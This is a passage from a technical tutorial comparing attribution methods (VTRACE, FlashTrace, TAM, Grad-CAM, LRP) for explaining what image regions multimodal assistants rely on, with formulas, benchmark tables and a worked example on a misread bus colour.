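Even after the path sum, text tokens tend to outscore image tokens. VTRACE corrects the balance by replacing the image, the prompt's text and then both with padding, and recording how far the reply's log-probability falls each time. It calls these drops $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$. The image's share comes from a Shapley calculation with two players, which averages the image's effect when the text is present and when it is absent:

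$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac12\,(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I).$$

Suppose the drops are 6 for the image, 10 for the text and 12 for both. Then $\phi_I = 4$ and $\phi_T = 8$, so the image should have a third of the total. If the path sum gives the image 1 and the text 9, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 4.5, which makes the totals 4.5 for the image and 9 for the text. When a contribution or a total is zero or negative, VTRACE does not change the scores.

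This step never changes the order of the image patches, so we can skip it if we only want a heat map. It also uses the log-probability of the whole reply, even when the target is a single word. The image may matter much more for a long description than for its last word, or much less.

### What the indirect paths add

Yuan and colleagues removed each part of VTRACE in turn and measured insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better). They ranked image tokens alone, then image and prompt tokens together.

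| Version | Image only, insertion | Image only, deletion | Joint, insertion | Joint, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

The indirect paths matter far more than the other two parts. Adding them also improved Information Flow Routes, an older method that scores direct contributions, so the benefit isn't specific to VTRACE's links.

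However, these tests keep the reply fixed, so removing the traffic light can't change "red" to "green". The scores measure how well the image supports each word given the words before it. They don't directly test the credit that the paths assign for choosing those earlier words. To test that credit, we can gray out the patch, let the model write a new reply and see whether the final answer changes. Li and colleagues reject removal tests for assistants because the text may change after each removal, but here we want to measure that change.

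Tracing relevance through written words can also miss important image regions that the words don't clearly reflect, a limitation Yuan and colleagues note for VTRACE. If a model used a detail without mentioning it, the trace can reach that detail only through its direct links to the answer or through the prompt's tokens.

### FlashTrace and a two-pass version for LRP

FlashTrace follows the chain for a limited number of steps. It first traces the final answer to the input and the reasoning. It then traces the reasoning words, each weighted by its score from the first step, and adds the input's share of this second result to the input's first score. Suppose the first step gives the input 10% and the reasoning 90%, and the second gives the input 30% of the reasoning's share. The input ends up with 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 37%, and the other 63% stays on the reasoning.

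Pan and colleagues used one extra step in all their experiments. On tasks that require following a series of variable assignments, FlashTrace recovered 51–76% of the important tokens, compared with 17–23% for AttnLRP. Tracing every reasoning word separately gave a slightly better deletion score on a question-answering task (0.116 versus 0.128), but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. These results are for text, and one extra step may not be enough when the evidence is in an image. In VTRACE, the image's share still grows after eight links, but this doesn't show whether one FlashTrace step is enough, because a single FlashTrace step already covers routes through many layers.

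We can add the same extra step to gradient times input and LRP with one more backward pass. Both methods are linear in the starting values, so that pass can start from a weighted sum of targets. In the traffic-light example, "red" received a relevance of 8 and its logit difference over "green" was 10, so we would start the second pass from 0.8 times that difference. With more words, we add up their weighted differences, leaving out any word whose difference is close to zero because its weight would be very large. This follows from the algebra, but we should still check it on new replies before relying on it.

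### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

When Li and colleagues developed the Token Activation Map (TAM), they had the opposite worry, that maps for later words repeat activations belonging to earlier ones. In one example, a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, and the map for "fork" also highlights the plate. TAM is designed to remove this overlap.

It starts from the CAM map, which scores how strongly the final vector at each image position matches the word. For the target word $t$, TAM averages the maps $A_k$ of all earlier words, including those in the prompt, and subtracts a multiple of the result:

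$$E = \frac{\sum_k r_k A_k}{\sum_k r_k}, \qquad s = \frac{A_t \cdot E}{E \cdot E}, \qquad A_t' = \max(0,\; A_t - sE).$$

The weight $r_k$ is the score the target word would get at the position of word $k$, with negative scores set to zero. If word $k$ is the same as the target, $r_k$ is also zero. The formula for $s$ is the least-squares solution, which makes $sE$ as close as possible to $A_t$.

Suppose the word "fork" scores 4 at the fork, 3 at the plate and 1 at the table, and the average map of the earlier words is (1, 4, 1) in the same places. Then $s = 17/18 \approx 0.94$, and the subtraction leaves about 3.06 at the fork, 0 at the plate and 0.06 at the table.

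The subtraction goes wrong when two words depend on the same image patches, as "red" and "bus" may in "a red bus". If the earlier map is exactly proportional to the map for "bus", the subtraction leaves nothing.

TAM then applies a filter to remove isolated bright spots. The filter sorts the nine values in each 3 by 3 window and averages them, giving the middle values the most weight. With weights that sum to 1, a single 9 among eight zeros becomes about 0.52, compared with 0 for a median filter and 1 for a plain average.

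Li and colleagues tested both parts with Qwen2-VL-2B on COCO captions. Object overlap compares the map with the outline of the object the word names. The function-word score is the share of the image that stays dark for words such as "is" and "the". The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, and all scores are percentages.

| Version | Object overlap | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
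| CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Subtraction only | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| Filter only | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Both | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

On its own, the subtraction mainly darkens the maps of function words and barely improves those of objects. Replacing TAM's filter with an ordinary Gaussian one gives a combined score of 38.16, so the exact filter matters little.

Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it doesn't involve changing the input to see how the model responds. As a check, they replaced the target word's map with that of a random earlier word, and object overlap fell to 6.2%. This shows that the map is specific to its word, but not that the subtracted activations had no influence on that word.

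A later method makes TAM's explanation less convincing. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions*, reverse the weights so that the words least related to the target count most in the subtraction. With the same filter, object overlap was almost unchanged at 27.07%, while the function-word score rose to 91.43%. Li and colleagues had also tried a plain average of the earlier maps, which gave an object overlap of 27.84%. Object overlap is therefore similar whether the weights favor related words, unrelated words or neither, so the subtraction probably removes a pattern that most maps share rather than interference from particular words.

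### Choosing between adding and subtracting

The plate in the image may have led the model to write "plate", which then made "fork" more likely. VTRACE adds this path because it is meant to trace everything in the input that led to "fork". TAM is meant to isolate the region that "fork" describes and the earlier words don't, so it removes the plate.

Indirect paths are better for tracing the final answer after a chain of reasoning, while subtraction is more useful for finding the object that each word of a caption names. Using both on the same map makes little sense, because the subtraction would remove much of what the paths added.

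The choice between a path sum and TAM matters most when the model makes a mistake. Suppose the model mentions a fork, but the photograph shows only a plate. The plate may well have caused the error, and a path sum can highlight it. TAM would tend to remove the plate from the map, leaving the map blank or with a few faint patches that rescaling makes look like evidence.

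## Choosing a method: what the comparisons show

A method can rank near the top of one comparison and far down in another. AttnLRP scored about half as high as Grad-CAM in the 2025 tests of TAM, but was among the strongest of the earlier methods in the 2026 tests of VTRACE. These results can both be right because the tests measure different things.

### The TAM and VTRACE scores

Li and colleagues used Qwen2-VL-2B to write one-sentence captions for 5,000 COCO photographs and scored the maps for individual words. The columns show the same three percentages as TAM's ablation.

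| Method | Object overlap | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| CP-LRP | 9.90 | 53.97 | 16.73 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| Raw attention | 8.20 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| Attention rollout | 5.74 | 96.50 | 10.83 |
| Gradient rollout | 1.27 | 99.51 | 2.51 |

On two other datasets, Grad-CAM's combined scores were 27.74 (GranDf) and 31.15 (OpenPSG), while both LRP variants scored between 19 and 22. Gradient rollout, a relative of the 2021 update rules, produces maps that are almost entirely dark, so it gets a nearly perfect function-word score but has almost no overlap with the objects.

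Yuan and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason step by step through questions from six benchmarks and kept each response fixed. They then blurred the image patches in up to 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the likelihood of the whole response. The table gives insertion scores (higher is better), then deletion scores (lower is better).

| Benchmark | AttnLRP | Attention rollout | FlashTrace | VTRACE |
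|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.555 / 0.394 | 0.600 / 0.352 |
| MathVista | 0.599 / 0.358 | 0.584 / 0.394 | 0.600 / 0.354 | 0.662 / 0.311 |
| MMMU | 0.612 / 0.419 | 0.627 / 0.444 | 0.618 / 0.417 | 0.665 / 0.379 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.593 / 0.413 | 0.604 / 0.444 | 0.583 / 0.429 | 0.645 / 0.378 |
| MathVerse | 0.610 / 0.360 | 0.624 / 0.384 | 0.644 / 0.341 | 0.684 / 0.296 |
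| VisualPuzzles | 0.531 / 0.324 | 0.525 / 0.380 | 0.510 / 0.358 | 0.557 / 0.309 |

Of the seven earlier methods in the test, AttnLRP was the best on both insertion and deletion for MMStar and VisualPuzzles, but on MathVerse it came fifth on insertion and fourth on deletion. Its rank also varied by model. On InternVL3.5-8B, it came fifth or sixth on five of six scores. Yuan and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or gradient-weighted attention, so we can't tell from their results how AttnLRP compares with either.

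### A random ranking as the yardstick

Insertion and deletion scores are easier to interpret together. Inserting the top 30% of a random ranking leaves a random 30% of the image visible, and so does deleting the top 70%. Averaged over many random rankings, the areas under the two curves are therefore equal, so insertion minus deletion is zero for any model. A useful map should score clearly above zero.

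AttnLRP's differences in the table range from 0.18 to 0.25. Yuan and colleagues force each curve to move in only one direction, so even a random ranking gets a small positive difference. The weakest method in their test, ReAGent, had differences of 0.05 to 0.07.

The gradient-based baselines in two 2025 papers look much worse by this measure. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) compared Grad-CAM with the 2021 update rules. They kept only questions for which the image clearly changed the answer's probability, and scored only the answer tokens that depended most on the image. The table again gives insertion, then deletion.

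| Model and benchmark | Grad-CAM | 2021 update rules |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMVP | 0.441 / 0.679 | 0.418 / 0.778 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MMStar | 0.372 / 0.689 | 0.283 / 0.869 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CV-Bench | 0.587 / 0.651 | 0.461 / 0.869 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Bench | 0.379 / 0.685 | 0.378 / 0.808 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, MMVP | 0.501 / 0.341 | 0.589 / 0.528 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, MMStar | 0.550 / 0.406 | 0.620 / 0.575 |
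| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, CV-Bench | 0.562 / 0.443 | 0.630 / 0.594 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, LLaVA-Bench | 0.549 / 0.334 | 0.655 / 0.589 |

On LLaVA-1.5, the difference is negative for both methods on every benchmark, so a random order would have done better. Background tokens that draw attention regardless of the word may partly explain this, but Xing and colleagues don't investigate it. On LLaVA-OneVision, both methods do better than a random order. The update rules score better on insertion there, but Grad-CAM has the larger difference on all four benchmarks.

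In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-CAM on object words in COCO captions. Their pointing score is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the object's outline.

| Model | Insertion / deletion | Pointing score | Memory | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.406 / 0.404 | 11.7% | 37 GB | 17 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.342 / 0.458 | 6.2% | 26 GB | 13 s |
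| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.417 / 0.477 | 14.3% | 44 GB | 25 s |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 0.499 / 0.504 | 22.1% | 82 GB | 41 s |

LLaVA-CAM does no better than a random order here. Explaining the whole caption instead of single words barely helped, with differences between −0.06 and 0.01. The only evidence for LLaVA-CAM's maps is example images, so there is little reason to trust them as a guide to what the model used.

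### Why the rankings disagree

Xing and colleagues also made maps by directly optimizing insertion and deletion scores, which measure how much the model relies on the highlighted regions. These maps should score about as well on those measures as any map can. For both LLaVA models, however, the maps' rank correlation with human attention on VQA-HAT was about −0.20. A map can therefore score very well on reliance while agreeing poorly with where people look.

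*AnswerMap* (2026) found a similar split between TAM and the 2021 update rules on Qwen3-VL-4B. TAM's maps were better at marking the spot where the model itself pointed when asked to locate an object in RefCOCOg photographs. But on GQA questions, graying out the eighth of the image ranked highest by the update rules changed 17.1% of the model's correct answers, compared with 8.8% for TAM.

**Sparse maps.** Li and colleagues use an automatic threshold to divide each map into bright and dark parts, then measure how well the bright part overlaps the object. LRP and attention maps tend to be sparse, so they can score low even when their bright patches are the right ones. Suppose an object covers 60 patches and the model used only two of them. A map that brightens just those two scores 2/60, or 3%, while a blob that covers 50 of the object's patches and 100 others scores 50/160, or 31%.

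A map that doesn't depend on the particular word being explained is nearly useless for a short answer, but it can do well on a long response that draws on much of the image. Attention rollout produces this kind of map. In *AnswerMap*'s GQA test, graying out the part of the image that rollout ranked highest changed 3.4% of the correct answers, while graying out a random region changed 4.5%. But when Yuan and colleagues scored whole responses from the same model on MathVerse, rollout beat AttnLRP on insertion by 0.618 to 0.596.

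The comparisons don't all test the same Grad-CAM. Li and colleagues' version is identical to CAM. It is useful for outlining objects but doesn't measure what information from them reached the answer position. Chen and colleagues test LLaVA-CAM instead, and Xing and colleagues don't specify which layer they use.

The confusion goes beyond assistants. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how papers use the term, reports that "Grad-CAM" refers to two calculations in the image-text model ALBEF. One uses self-attention in the last layer of the vision encoder, and the other uses cross-attention in the third layer of the multimodal encoder. A "Grad-CAM" score is hard to interpret without knowing which tensor it came from.

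**The vision encoder.** Yuan and colleagues test maps by blurring pixels and running the encoder again, but AttnLRP scores the image tokens that the encoder produces. The token for a patch of sky may hold a summary of the scene that barely changes when the patch is blurred, so a map that correctly highlights the token would lose points. Blurring also changes the image features that Qwen3-VL adds at later layers of the language model, but a trace to the language model's input misses them.

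**Negative scores.** The VTRACE test ranks patches by the absolute size of their scores, which puts signed methods at a disadvantage. If three patches have scores of 5, −4 and 3, the test blurs the −4 patch before the 3 patch, although the −4 marks evidence against the response and removing it should make the response more likely. The deletion curve can't rise, so blurring that patch would leave the curve flat and waste a step.

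A method can score much worse as a baseline in another paper than in its own. Xing and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.811 and a deletion score of 0.366 for their optimization method with LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMVP. Chen and colleagues tested the same method and got 0.583 and 0.578, even when they scored only the tokens that depended on the image. The two papers scale their scores and prepare the questions differently, but scaling can't explain the whole discrepancy, because the insertion and deletion scores of Chen and colleagues' own method differed by 0.18 on the same tokens. Chen and colleagues describe the optimization method as sensitive to its parameters.

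Studies of TAM also differ on how well it works across models. Its developers measured how much its maps overlapped with the objects and found about equal results in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-2B. Chen and colleagues, however, measured pointing scores of 14.3% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 40.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both results may be correct, because one stray bright token can decide a pointing score while hardly affecting the overlap.

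The LRP baselines in the TAM comparison may also be weaker than they need to be. TAM's smoothing filter alone raised CAM's object overlap by 3.6 points, but Li and colleagues report no LRP results with it. AttnLRP and CP-LRP scored almost the same, so their low scores probably have a shared cause, such as sparse, unfiltered maps.

### Does removing image parts spoil the test?

Li and colleagues chose localization because they consider removal tests invalid for assistants. An image classifier always gives a score for "bus", however much of the image is removed, but an assistant may write a different sentence after each removal, and that sentence may not contain the word we want to explain. They also object to the computation needed to run the model again for every region and token.

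Scoring a fixed response avoids both problems. We keep the original words in the input and measure their probability with the changed image, even if the model would no longer write them. One forward pass scores every word, so a curve with 20 steps takes 21 passes.

Liang and colleagues applied this kind of test to TAM, using object words in COCO captions. With Qwen2-VL-2B, deleting the 30% of the image that TAM ranked highest lowered the word's log-probability by 2.18 on average, equivalent to dividing its probability by about nine. They stopped at 30% because larger masks produce images unlike the model's usual inputs.

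With a fixed response, earlier words can still reveal the answer, as "red" did in the traffic-light example. For a short answer, we can let the model answer again and count how often the answer changes, as *AnswerMap* does. For a long response, it is best to report the fixed-response score to evaluate the map and a new response to test the claim that a region changed the outcome.

### All three families on the same models

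In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Grad-CAM, gradient-weighted attention and a version of LRP on the same six assistants, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B. The assistants answered yes-or-no questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

Xiong and colleagues' test comes closer than most to checking both where the evidence is and whether the model relies on it. They used radiology datasets that supplied a box around each finding. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly, changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box, and kept its answer when they edited the background instead. This left 1,880 samples across the models and three datasets. They converted every map into boxes and measured precision (the share of the predicted area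 inside the true box) and recall (the share of the true box that the prediction covers).

| Method | ImaGenome, precision / recall | VinDr-CXR, precision / recall | PadChest-GR, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.81 / 80.62 | 11.95 / 68.91 | 26.01 / 78.36 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.25 / 99.90 | 7.73 / 100.00 | 22.73 / 100.00 |
| LRP | 22.61 / 6.84 | 3.39 / 7.34 | 11.79 / 6.89 |

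Gradient-weighted attention had the best overlap of the 11 existing methods on two of the three datasets, but its recall of 100% means that its boxes covered practically the whole X-ray, so it did not locate anything. If a box has to enclose every patch above a threshold, two stray patches in opposite corners are enough to make it cover the whole image. Also, four of the six models are versions of Gemma 3 or built on it, and Gemma 3's extra normalization layers can cancel this method's link scores.

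The whole-image boxes are a useful baseline because their precision equals the share of the X-ray that the true box covers. Grad-CAM is slightly above this baseline on all three datasets, and LRP is well below it. This is the strongest evidence against LRP in these comparisons, but it comes from one kind of image and depends on turning sparse maps into boxes. Xiong and colleagues also don't report insertion or deletion scores, which would show whether LRP's small regions mattered.

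### Which method for which purpose

No method wins often enough to be the default for everything. To outline the object that a caption names, TAM is a good choice on recent Qwen models, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it took only 2 to 5 seconds. For explaining an answer, these are reasonable starting points:

| Purpose | Method | Where to stop | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | Grad-CAM, without noisy copies | Projector output | One backward pass | Averaged gradients highlight tokens that the answer didn't use |
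| Debugging a wrong answer | AttnLRP and CP-LRP, from the wrong word minus the right one | Image tokens | Two backward passes and some removal tests | Relevance ends on earlier words of the reply |
| Signed evidence | CP-LRP with the epsilon rule, from a logit difference | Image tokens | One backward pass | Large positive and negative scores nearly cancel |
| Internal neurons | AttnLRP, multiplying each activation by its modified gradient | The layer that holds the neurons | One backward pass for all layers | A neuron scores highly but has no clear meaning |
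| Pixel detail | AttnLRP in the language model, CP-LRP with the gamma rule in the encoder | Pixels, also summed over patches | One backward pass, after tuning gamma | Noise, and loss of evidence against the answer |
| No LRP patch or license | Gradient-weighted attention, from a logit difference | Image tokens | One backward pass, with all attention weights in memory | Early tokens gain relevance in deep models |

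These recommendations are based partly on the algebra of each method because the comparisons leave gaps. For example, none of them includes reported results for Grad-CAM at the projector output. LRP keeps negative scores, so it is the best choice for signed evidence regardless of its rank on a benchmark that ignores the sign.

A map for a wrong answer is still worth making, but it needs extra care, including a removal test. On MMMU, the difference between AttnLRP's insertion and deletion scores was 0.20 for responses with correct answers and 0.16 for those with wrong ones. On MMStar, the difference was about the same for both.

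When the choice of method matters, about 100 suitable questions are enough to compare two or three methods against a random order on the model in use. This comparison is better evidence than a published ranking for a different model.

### A worked case

Suppose a photograph shows a blue bus in front of a shop with a red sign, and LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "red" when asked "What color is the bus?" We want to know why. The numbers in this example are invented.

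We run the finished reply through the model again and take the logits at the position before "red". The logit is 18.2 for "red" and 16.7 for "blue", so the target is their difference, 1.5. Both words are single tokens here. For a longer phrase, Fanelli, Cetinic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*, averaged the maps of its tokens, after finding informally that the first token's map can miss the distinctive part of the phrase.

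Before making a map, we check that the answer depends on the image. Replacing the photograph with a heavily blurred copy lowers the difference from 1.5 to 0.1, so this answer does depend on it. The check matters because Xing and colleagues found that, for a quarter of MMVP questions, completely blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%.

We then use CP-LRP and AttnLRP to trace relevance back to the 576 image tokens and add up the scores by region. To test these scores, we gray out each region's pixels, run the encoder again and record how the logit difference changes.

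| Region | Tokens | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Change after graying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop sign | 14 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| Bus | 90 | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Rest of the image | 472 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Text | – | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

The CP-LRP scores add up to 1.5, as they should. With both methods, the sign supports "red" and the bus supports "blue", and the results of the removals are consistent with this. Without the sign, the difference is −0.2, and when the model answers again, it writes "blue". Graying out any one of 20 random regions of the same size changes the difference by at most 0.3 and doesn't change the answer.

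The map can then go into a report with a caption like this:

> This map uses CP-LRP to trace support for "red" over "blue" back to the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B's answer to "What color is the bus?" Orange patches favor "red" and purple patches favor "blue". The image tokens hold 40% of the absolute relevance. Graying out the shop sign changed the answer to "blue", but graying out 20 random regions of the same size did not.

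The accompanying notes should give the exact model version and number format, the full prompt and reply, the library version, and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling. They should include the AttnLRP map too, even though it agrees. They should also say how we chose the photograph and which other methods, layers and target words we tried, because anyone who makes enough maps of the same answer will eventually get one that fits the explanation they already had in mind.
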